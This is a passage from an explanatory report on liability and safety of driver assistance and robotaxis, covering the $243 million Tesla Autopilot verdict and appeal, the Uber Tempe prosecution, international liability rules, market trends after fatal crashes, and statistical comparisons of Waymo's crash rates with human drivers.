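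Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to trial anyway, because a crash can have more than one legal cause. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes. Bloom found that a jury could reasonably conclude that Autopilot's design had made him complacent.

### How the jury reached $243 million

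On 1 August 2025, after a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share would have been $86.43 million, but he was not a defendant because Benavides Leon's family had settled with him in 2021. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone had to pay, bringing its total to $242.57 million.

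Tesla would have paid $129 million if it had been wholly at fault but owed no punitive damages. The punitive damages therefore cost it far more than it saved by sharing fault with the driver. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data and evidence that it overstated what Autopilot could do. In October 2025 Judge Bloom penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the victims' side did not exist.

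The case was also unusually favourable to the people suing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. Tesla had won both of its earlier trials over Autopilot crashes in California (Insurance Journal). One verdict cleared Autopilot in the death of a driver who had been drinking (Fortune, 2023). Carmakers are much more exposed when driver assistance kills a bystander, because the bystander never agreed to watch the road.

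### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash and that it had no duty to warn him.

Business groups have taken Tesla's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such large verdicts an "innovation tax". It argues that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight, and that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. The hindsight argument is reasonable for emergency braking, because the victims' experts could not name a car that would have stopped, but it is weaker for limits on where Autopilot works, because Super Cruise already had such limits.

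The appeal could sharply reduce the award without clearing Tesla. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom tripled the full $129 million in compensation, for a cap of $387 million. Tesla's supporters say she should have tripled only Tesla's $42.57 million share. They also argue that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount as the compensation, because the compensation is already large.

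| Possible ruling | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Only the last two outcomes in the table would cost it less than that settlement, before interest and legal fees.

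The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not a strong objection, because a company can deserve punishment for its conduct even when someone else caused more of the harm. *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) helps Tesla more. In that case, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such rulings. But the *Banner* court ruled before any trial, whereas the *Benavides* jury had heard three weeks of evidence.

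Florida's legislature could also change the rules for future cases. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a state bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make these systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but senators can reintroduce it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the judgment. No ruling on the appeal is known as of early December 2026.

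### Settlements since the verdict

In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, according to Chen's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). In 2023, Story, 71, had left her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter had sued the driver and Tesla. Neither side disclosed the settlement terms.

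Less than three months later, Tesla settled another California case, over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez in February 2023. His Model S, with Autopilot on, had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled him about what Autopilot could do. The judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let that claim proceed. In *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, Lambert (2026) sees a pattern of Tesla settling such cases just before a jury can hear them.

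The *Benavides* verdict in August 2025 gave Tesla a stronger reason to settle fatal crash cases, but the company had already settled others before then. Because the settlement terms are secret, nobody outside the cases can tell whether the verdict has raised the amounts Tesla pays.

A pending case in Texas could show how much a driver's own actions protect the carmaker. In Katy, near Houston, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family has sued Tesla and the driver, who says Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB has since found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. Tesla should have a stronger defence in Katy than in McGee's case, because McGee pressed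 the accelerator only far enough to go faster while the car kept steering.

### The prosecution of Uber's safety driver

Prosecutors treated the human and the company differently after Uber's test car killed Herzberg in Tempe. The local county prosecutors had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so they passed the question of charging the company to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain the decision in detail. The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's poor safety culture until eight months later.

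In August 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television and said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

There was a real case against Vasquez, since Uber paid her to watch the road and she was looking down. A company is harder to convict when no single person made all the decisions that led to a death. At Uber, one group designed the software, another switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and managers removed the second crew member. Vasquez, the only person to receive a criminal sentence, had no say in any of those decisions.

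### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

Vasquez fits Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

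The *Benavides* verdict supports only part of this argument. The jury did assign 67% of the fault to the nearest human, McGee, but he had far more control than the people Elish has in mind. He chose to speed and reach for his phone, and he could have avoided the crash by looking up, so 67% is not obviously too much.

The jury also held Tesla liable for encouraging the driver's inattention, the kind of responsibility Elish fears companies will escape. Money helps explain why this happened in Key Largo and not in Tempe. The prospect of a large award gave lawyers good reason to spend years building a case against Tesla, while prosecutors had no similar incentive to charge Uber. Even so, the verdict came more than six years after the Key Largo crash, and until then Tesla could keep telling customers and other courts that the driver was to blame.

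### Rules in Britain, Germany, the EU and California

American families often have to prove a defect before a carmaker pays them. In Britain and Germany, an insurer generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates self-driving from driver assistance. The government will decide which cars count as self-driving, and a named company will have to answer for how each one drives. While the system is driving, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat for the way the car drives, though that person must still take over when the car issues a proper request. Drivers using driver assistance get no such protection. A company that hides safety information from the government can commit a crime, which would have been relevant to Cruise. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car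 was driving itself. The government has said it plans to bring the 2024 Act's full system into force in the second half of 2027.

In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for deaths and injuries the car causes, even if nobody was careless and whether a human or a computer was driving. The keeper must have insurance. The maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one crash rises from €5 million to €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. In the invented crosswalk death, the family would therefore claim from the same insurer under all three arrangements.

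The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes a carmaker liable for a defect introduced by one of its updates. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect seems likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. As under the old directive, a maker cannot reduce what it owes the victim because someone else was also careless, although it can seek a contribution from that person. A pedestrian's family could collect the full amount from the maker of a defective Level 2 system, even if the driver was on the phone. But European awards are usually much smaller than American ones, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

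California has changed much less. Since July 2026, its police have been able to give notices to driverless car companies, but these carry no fine and don't determine compensation. Each notice goes to the DMV, which can consider it when deciding on permits. A notice might also help a victim's lawyers show that the car broke a rule.

### Do carmakers stay at Level 2 to avoid liability?

Vivek Beriwal of S&P Global Mobility told AutoInformed that a Level 3 carmaker is expected to accept liability while its system is driving. According to Beriwal, this has led some companies to add features to hands-free Level 2 systems and put off Level 3.

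Beriwal is an outside analyst, and carmakers have other reasons to wait. Level 3 systems need more expensive equipment because nobody is watching the road. Consumers also wanted Level 2 more than Level 3 in S&P Global Mobility's 2025 survey of nearly 8,000 people in eight countries. Fear of liability has not stopped GM, which plans to introduce a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road. BYD has promised to pay for some accidents at Level 2, where it could leave more of the cost with the driver. Liability is probably one of several reasons for waiting, and it would matter most to a company that doubted its own system.

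The financial advantage of Level 2 also depends on how often each system crashes. If a carmaker pays a third of the cost of each death at Level 2 and all of it at Level 3, it pays the same total when the Level 3 system causes a third as many deaths. Early Level 3 systems might cause that few, since many work only in slow motorway traffic, where there are few pedestrians. Without punitive damages, though, a carmaker would pay less for software of the same quality on the same roads if a human supervised it.

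The *Benavides* verdict weakens this advantage for carmakers that handle driver assistance badly. A careful company can avoid much of what the jury held against Tesla by limiting where the system works, monitoring the driver's eyes with a camera and choosing a modest name. GM has done most of this with Super Cruise. The verdict should therefore push carmakers towards stricter versions of Level 2 more than towards Level 3, where they could no longer assign any of the fault to the driver. They also have a financial reason to make these changes, since one award as large as the one against Tesla would equal about 60% of the revenue GM expects from Super Cruise in 2026.

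## Whether sales and investment moved toward driver assistance

Carmakers have some financial reasons to keep a human responsible for the car, and many drivers say they prefer that too. If fatal crashes strengthen these preferences, driver assistance should make up a growing share of sales and investment. That share is hard to measure because driver assistance and fully autonomous driving don't compete in a single market. Carmakers sell driver assistance with a car or as a monthly subscription, while robotaxi companies sell rides.

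Either driver assistance or driverless cars can look dominant, depending on the measure. In autumn 2026 Tesla had 1.74 million users of Full Self-Driving, and about half of them paid $99 a month, which comes to roughly $1 billion a year. Waymo provided more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. At an illustrative average fare of $20, those rides would bring in $520 million a year, and Tesla would have two-thirds of the combined revenue from the two services. Measured by miles driven with nobody watching the road, Waymo would have nearly all of the total.

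Several measures are more useful than a single market share for tracking sales and investment. They include the fitment rate (the share of new cars that have a driver-assistance system), subscriptions, paid rides, research spending and cancelled programmes. A steady rise in any of them is weak evidence that crashes had an effect, because an effect should change the trend soon after a crash.

### Level 2 in new cars

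The best American figures on how many vehicles have driver assistance features come from a partnership in which carmakers share data with the government. MITRE's *PARTS* covers about 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 from nine carmakers, which together have about 80% of the US market. By 2023, 10 of the 14 features it tracked were in more than 50% of vehicles, and five were in more than 90%. In the partnership's 2021 report, no feature had exceeded 75%.

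The most common features, at 91% to 94%, only warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together make a Level 2 system, had each passed 50%. Tesla was not among the nine carmakers, so the figures leave out the best-known Level 2 system.

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in the middle of this period, but carmakers had already decided to install many of the driver-assistance features. In 2016, for example, 20 of them promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022.

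In China, the Level 2 share of new cars grew by almost 10 percentage points a year up to 2025 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown came after the Tongling crash of March 2025 but would probably have happened anyway, because the share had reached two-thirds and had less room to grow. The figures can't show whether growth slowed in the month of the crash or a year later.

### Tesla's subscribers and Waymo's riders

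Subscriptions are a better measure of customers' choices than the number of cars that come with driver assistance installed. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that Tesla had 1.74 million Full Self-Driving users in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. That total includes people who bought the software outright but not those on a free trial. In North America, 75% of newly delivered Teslas had the software, up from 55% in the previous quarter.

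Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, 2.1% fewer than a year earlier (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*), so higher car sales don't explain the demand for its subscriptions. But the company doesn't publish how many subscribers cancel, and it has a reason to advertise strong demand while it seeks approval abroad.

The growth is also weak evidence that customers want a human in charge. Tesla says that by summer 2027 it will offer private owners a version that needs no supervision, in approved areas and on cars with its newest hardware. Stumpf thinks buyers increasingly believe the current system will become truly autonomous. If so, many of them are supervising the car only until they no longer have to, and their subscriptions show confidence in full automation.

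Waymo's rides have grown at a similar rate. Barron's *More Self-Driving Controversy Isn't Bad For Tesla. It's Bad For Everyone* put them at more than 250,000 a week in August 2025. Sataua, writing during the company's freeway pause, reported more than half a million a week by November 2026. Doubling in 15 months is growth of about 75% a year, but this rate is rough because both figures are round minimums.

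Waymo's ridership is a poor measure of trust, because it grew even as Americans' impression of the company declined. Still, driver assistance and robotaxis both grew quickly over the same period, so it seems unlikely that many customers moved from one to the other.

### Research spending

Tesla's accounts show why research spending is a difficult measure of investment in driver assistance. The company spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, up 69% from a year earlier, and its capital spending more than doubled to $4.73 billion, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Some of this money went to humanoid robots and other AI projects. The rest can't easily be divided between driver assistance and robotaxis, because Tesla develops closely related software for both.

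Tesla's robotaxi service is still small. By the end of September 2026, its robotaxis had driven almost 3.2 million km (2 million miles) without a human driver, less than 1% of the distance Waymo had reported by the end of June.

Cancelled programmes are clearer evidence of whether investment moved, since a company has to choose what to stop. GM and Ford both left robotaxis, mainly because of cost, and moved some of the engineers to driver assistance. More recently, several European carmakers have dropped Level 3 systems.

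### Carmakers withdraw Level 3

Mercedes-Benz no longer offers Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reports that the company left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and removed it from the revised EQS. In November, Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the system had limited practical use. He said being first with a new technology did not guarantee that it met customers' needs.

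Drive Pilot was expensive for how little drivers could use it. According to 快科技, it worked only at speeds up to 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, on congested motorways that Mercedes had mapped in detail. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. Its replacement is a Level 2 system that can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights in cities. The new system helps on far more of the journey, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

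BMW also does not offer Level 3 in the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready. It shelved the system before selling any because of cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

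The same article also mentions the legal risk of Level 3, so fear of liability may have contributed. The reasons reported for the three companies' decisions do not include a fatal crash.

These companies are still working on cars that drive themselves. Mercedes is testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta, and Burzer expects Level 4 cars to enter mass production after 2030. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, describes Mercedes and BMW leaving Level 3 for now while driver assistance takes over more tasks and robotaxis advance. If distrust after crashes had caused the retreat from Level 3, Mercedes would more likely have cancelled its robotaxi project than its Level 3 system for traffic jams.

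### What buyers say they want

In 2025 the research firm AutoPacific surveyed nearly 18,000 American drivers who planned to buy a new car within three years. AutoConnectedCar's *New Car Buyers Want Self-Driving, ADAS Features & FADs* reports that 43% wanted hands-off motorway driving under their own supervision, 20 points more than in 2024. Interest in driverless cars also rose, which fits growing comfort with automation in general better than the view that buyers are choosing driver assistance instead of driverless cars.

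Much of this demand is weak. Only a third of the people who wanted hands-off driving called it a must-have, or about 14% of everyone surveyed.

The median age of AutoPacific's respondents also fell from 44 to 39 in one year, far faster than the population of car buyers could have changed, so the two surveys probably reached somewhat different kinds of people. But age can't explain the whole increase in demand for hands-off driving. If the share of respondents under 40 had risen from 40% to 52%, for example, demand would have risen by only 12 points even if everyone under 40 wanted the feature and nobody older did.

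The consulting firm BCG and the parts supplier Bosch asked consumers about crashes more directly in a survey. More than 55% were willing to pay extra for a car with the most advanced driver assistance, but 40% reported a substantial loss of trust after hearing about an AI-related crash. Because the question concerned cars with "AI-powered" driver assistance, the result supports the view that a death involving driver assistance harms driver assistance, but it isn't direct evidence about the effect of a robotaxi death. The loss of trust may also fade by the time people next buy a car.

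Unnecessary interventions, such as braking for no reason, can also put people off driver assistance. More than 40% of the users in the same survey had experienced one, and 16% of drivers of premium cars switched features off permanently afterwards.

These surveys have commercial sponsors. AutoPacific sells research to carmakers, Bosch sells them driver-assistance systems, and BCG advises them on how to make money from the technology. All three benefit if carmakers believe demand is strong. The finding that 40% lost trust is more credible than the finding that 55% would pay extra, because lost trust goes against Bosch's commercial interest.

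### Did share prices move?

Investors can react to a crash within hours, so share prices might reveal an effect that quarterly sales figures miss. Economists look for one with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected from the market that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from trading before the event.

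EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics* explains how rivals' abnormal returns can show what investors make of a company's bad news. Rivals' shares fall too if investors think the news is bad for the industry, but rise if investors expect rivals to win the damaged company's business. The three views predict different results for a fatal robotaxi crash.

| View | Other robotaxi companies | Driver-assistance suppliers |
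|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance gains | Fall | Rise |
| Driver assistance suffers too | Fall | Fall |
| The damage falls on one company | Little change, or rise | Little change |

No such study of rivals and suppliers is known for either the 2018 Tempe crash or the 2023 Cruise crash. One reason may be that few of the relevant companies had useful share prices. In 2018 Uber was still private, Waymo was a small part of Alphabet, and Mobileye, a leading supplier of driver-assistance technology, belonged to Intel. By October 2023 Mobileye's shares were trading again, but workers at Cruise's parent, GM, were on strike, which could also have affected GM's share price.

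The share price of the chipmaker Nvidia is a rough substitute. Nvidia suspended its own self-driving tests on 27 March 2018, nine days after Herzberg's death. Sage and Rai reported for Reuters that its shares were down 4% that afternoon, a loss of nearly $6 billion, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Declines After Suspending Self-Driving Car Testing* put the fall at up to 7.7%. Electronic Design cites a Wall Street Journal column that reported a 12% loss since the crash, even though Uber did not use Nvidia's self-driving system.

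Nvidia's 7.7% fall looks like spillover from the crash to a company that had done nothing wrong, but the figure overstates the effect. The Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology shares, lost almost 3% on the day Nvidia suspended testing. If Nvidia normally moved one and a half times as much as the index, the market would account for about 4.5 percentage points of the fall. Investors may also have reacted more to Nvidia's announcement than to the crash. And because Nvidia sold chips for both driverless cars and driver assistance, we can't tell from its share price which business they were worried about.

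Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected investment in self-driving technology to rise after the death, according to Autoblog (2018). He had a commercial interest in saying so, but investors did put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit the following year.

Share prices have reacted differently to deaths involving driver assistance. Tesla's shares did not fall on the news of the first Autopilot death in 2016. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told Fortune (2016) not to read much into this, because Elon Musk's large holding influenced the shares. Xiaomi's shares fell after the Chengdu crash by the most since April 2025, according to CNBC's *Xiaomi shares see biggest drop since April after fatal EV crash* (2025).

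A fatal crash can bring suppliers more business. Reuters' *Tesla’s Crash May Speed up Race for This New Technology* (2016) reported that investors and analysts expected the first Autopilot death to speed up the adoption of more sensitive sensors. But driverless cars also need good sensors, so this gain would not be limited to driver assistance.

On 1 August 2025, the day of the $243 million Autopilot verdict, Tesla's shares fell 1.8%, Ford's 2.3%, GM's 1.5% and Alphabet's 1.4%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, according to Barron's. Relative to the index, Tesla was down 0.2 percentage points, Ford was down 0.7, GM was up 0.1 and Alphabet was up 0.2, all ordinary daily movements. If Tesla's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, they did 1.4 points better than expected. Investors apparently did not expect the verdict to hurt Tesla much or to help its rivals.

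*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found a negative effect on the companies' value. It does not show whether competitors gain or lose. A scandal can spread within the car industry, as when Volkswagen's admission in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests also hurt the shares of European competitors and suppliers. But Volkswagen had deliberately broken the law, and investors had reason to suspect other carmakers of doing the same.

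### Does any trend change at the date of a crash?

The table sets four series against the crash, or news of a crash, that might have changed them.

| Series | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly orders for Xiaomi's SU7 | Tongling crash, 29 March 2025 | 83,400 in March | 35,600 in April |
| Level 2 share of new cars in China | Tongling crash, 29 March 2025 | Rose almost 10 points a year from 2020 to 2025 | Rose 5.6 points from 2025 to July 2026 |
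| Tesla Full Self-Driving users | News of two deaths, end of August 2026 | Nearly 1.5 million in the second quarter | 1.74 million in the third quarter |
| Waymo's weekly rides | Dallas crash, 7 August 2026 | More than 250,000 in August 2025 | More than 500,000 in November 2026 |

Only Xiaomi's orders changed sharply at the time of a crash, and that crash involved driver assistance. Tesla gained about 250,000 users in the quarter when the two deaths became public, above its quarterly average of 175,000 for the year. But the news came with only a month left in the quarter, and few customers may have heard it. Waymo's figures are too far apart in time to show a dip of a few weeks.

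*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses reports of automated vehicle incidents to formally test whether average risk differed between the six months before and after each of 17 events, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. After the first Autopilot death in 2016, risk rose by 0.84 standard deviations, but the increase was far from statistically significant. The paper suggests that fatal crashes lead companies to pause their operations, so the six months afterwards reflect both the crash and the companies' response.

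The test may be too weak to detect even a sizable effect from a fatal crash, since a rise of 1.97 standard deviations after a 2017 change in federal policy was also not significant. Incident reports are also a poor guide to sales, because a crash can lead people to report more problems without leading them to buy fewer cars.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

To separate a crash's effect from everything else that changes over time, researchers could compare cities where the crash was big news with similar cities where it was not. Suppose a robotaxi causes a death in Phoenix and the service keeps running. In the six months before the crash, 30% of new-car buyers in both groups of cities subscribe to driver assistance. In the next six months, the share rises to 34% in the exposed cities and 33% in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

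(34 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 1 percentage point

A positive effect would support substitution, and a negative one would support spillover. An effect close to zero would probably mean that the crash hurt only the robotaxi company or that customers did not react at all. The method assumes that without the crash, subscriptions would have grown equally in both groups. Researchers can partly check this by comparing whether subscriptions in the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years.

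It would take a lot of data. With 10,000 buyers in each group and each period, the standard error would be:

√(4 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

A one-point effect would be indistinguishable from chance. With 100,000 buyers in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points, and the same effect would be fairly clear. Carmakers that sell subscriptions should have such data by city and month. However, anything else that affected only one group, such as a local discount, would add further error.

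Choosing the cities is harder. A fatal robotaxi crash would be national news, so people in the comparison cities would hear about it too, and the method would underestimate the crash's effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring how heavily local news outlets covered the crash. They would also have to avoid cases like San Francisco in 2023, where Cruise's cars disappeared within weeks of the crash, so any change in subscriptions could just as easily have come from losing the service as from losing trust in it.

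The fitment, subscription and ride figures available so far do not compare cities exposed to the crash with unexposed ones. Even a good comparison would miss the effect of decisions that carmakers make for the whole country. When GM moved engineers from Cruise to Super Cruise, customers in every city could expect the same improvements, so the move would create no difference between exposed and unexposed cities even if the crash had caused it.

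## Whether a shift to driver assistance would save lives

If a fatal crash moved customers and investment towards driver assistance, the shift would save lives only if assisted drivers crash less often than the driverless cars they would otherwise have used. The evidence on driverless cars comes almost entirely from Waymo, because its American rivals don't publish enough about how far their cars drive. The evidence on driver assistance is thinner and varies greatly by feature.

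### The IIHS study of Waymo's crashes

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, the insurers' research body. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact during those years, while Americans leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

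The researchers started with 736 crashes from all companies and judged that 159 might have been reported to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

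The gap was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. The method may partly explain the San Francisco result, since Waymo drove mainly in the dense city while the human figures also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas.

Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal data they had to use. Companies had filed 1,692 records for only 977 incidents, and nearly all the accounts contained redactions. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

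### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own analysis covers more miles, 271.3 million without a driver through the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%.

These percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the police count of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, its method gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, five times the 1.27 that the IIHS researchers calculated for the wider urban area.

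Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 47% below even the lower benchmark of 1.27. The comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact figure of 82% is weaker.

Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Police records of human crashes leave out vehicles that made no contact too, so the comparison is fair, but it would miss some harm, such as the freeway collision beside a stopped Waymo that Understanding AI described.

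### Software, roads, empty cars and comparison groups

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports objections from several independent researchers. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, noted that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. IIHS and Waymo both partly addressed this by leaving freeways out of the figures for human drivers. But 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so the two groups probably still drove on different kinds of roads. The results also provide little evidence about safety on freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars because of their trouble with construction zones.

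Like Bryan Reimer, Liu and Phil Koopman are concerned about changing software, and they object to pooling years of driving by different versions. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because bad software could make the whole fleet dangerous overnight. But if Waymo did this, it might never drive far enough with any one version for anyone to judge that version's safety. The pooled figures rule out a large recent decline in safety. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its reported reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. If its injury-crash rate had doubled in those six months, the overall reduction would have dropped to about 75%.

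Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no occupants, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Empty cars therefore explain part of the fall in injuries, but they can't explain all of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

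Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its cars safe without describing how much remote staff help them. Waymo's crash figures already include any benefit from that help. The figures could get worse if the fleet grew faster than the remote staff.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and a passenger deciding between Waymo and Uber would rather know how Waymo compares with Uber's drivers. In July 2026, researchers in New York reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers. They later retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*.

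According to an opinion article in City Journal, the problem was probably that the city used a much narrower definition of serious injury for professional drivers. For all New York traffic, the data showed about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. For taxis and ride-hailing cars, the ratio was almost 1 to 1, which would mean that their drivers hardly ever seriously injured anyone without killing someone. The report's comparison of all injury crashes used more data and favoured Waymo, which had 0.71 crashes per million miles against 2.15 for New York's for-hire cars. But Waymo's miles came from other cities, so this doesn't show how it would perform in New York.

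### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, ordinary traffic would have produced:

271.3 million × 1.10 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.0 deaths

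As far as anyone has reported, no driverless Waymo has been at fault for a death. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, a fleet that should expect 3.0 of them has a chance of e^−3.0, or about 5%, of having none. The same reasoning gives the highest death rate that a record of zero leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

3.0 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles

That is almost exactly the national rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a similar result from the research organisation RAND, which calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has therefore only just driven far enough for a record without deaths to suggest that its cars are no deadlier than average traffic. Showing that they are much safer would take far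 more miles.

Even this comparison is too favorable to Waymo, because the national rate includes every road death, whoever caused it, while the zero includes only deaths that were a Waymo's fault. If human drivers are to blame for 80% of road deaths, Waymo's expected number of at-fault deaths would be 2.4, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of reaching zero.

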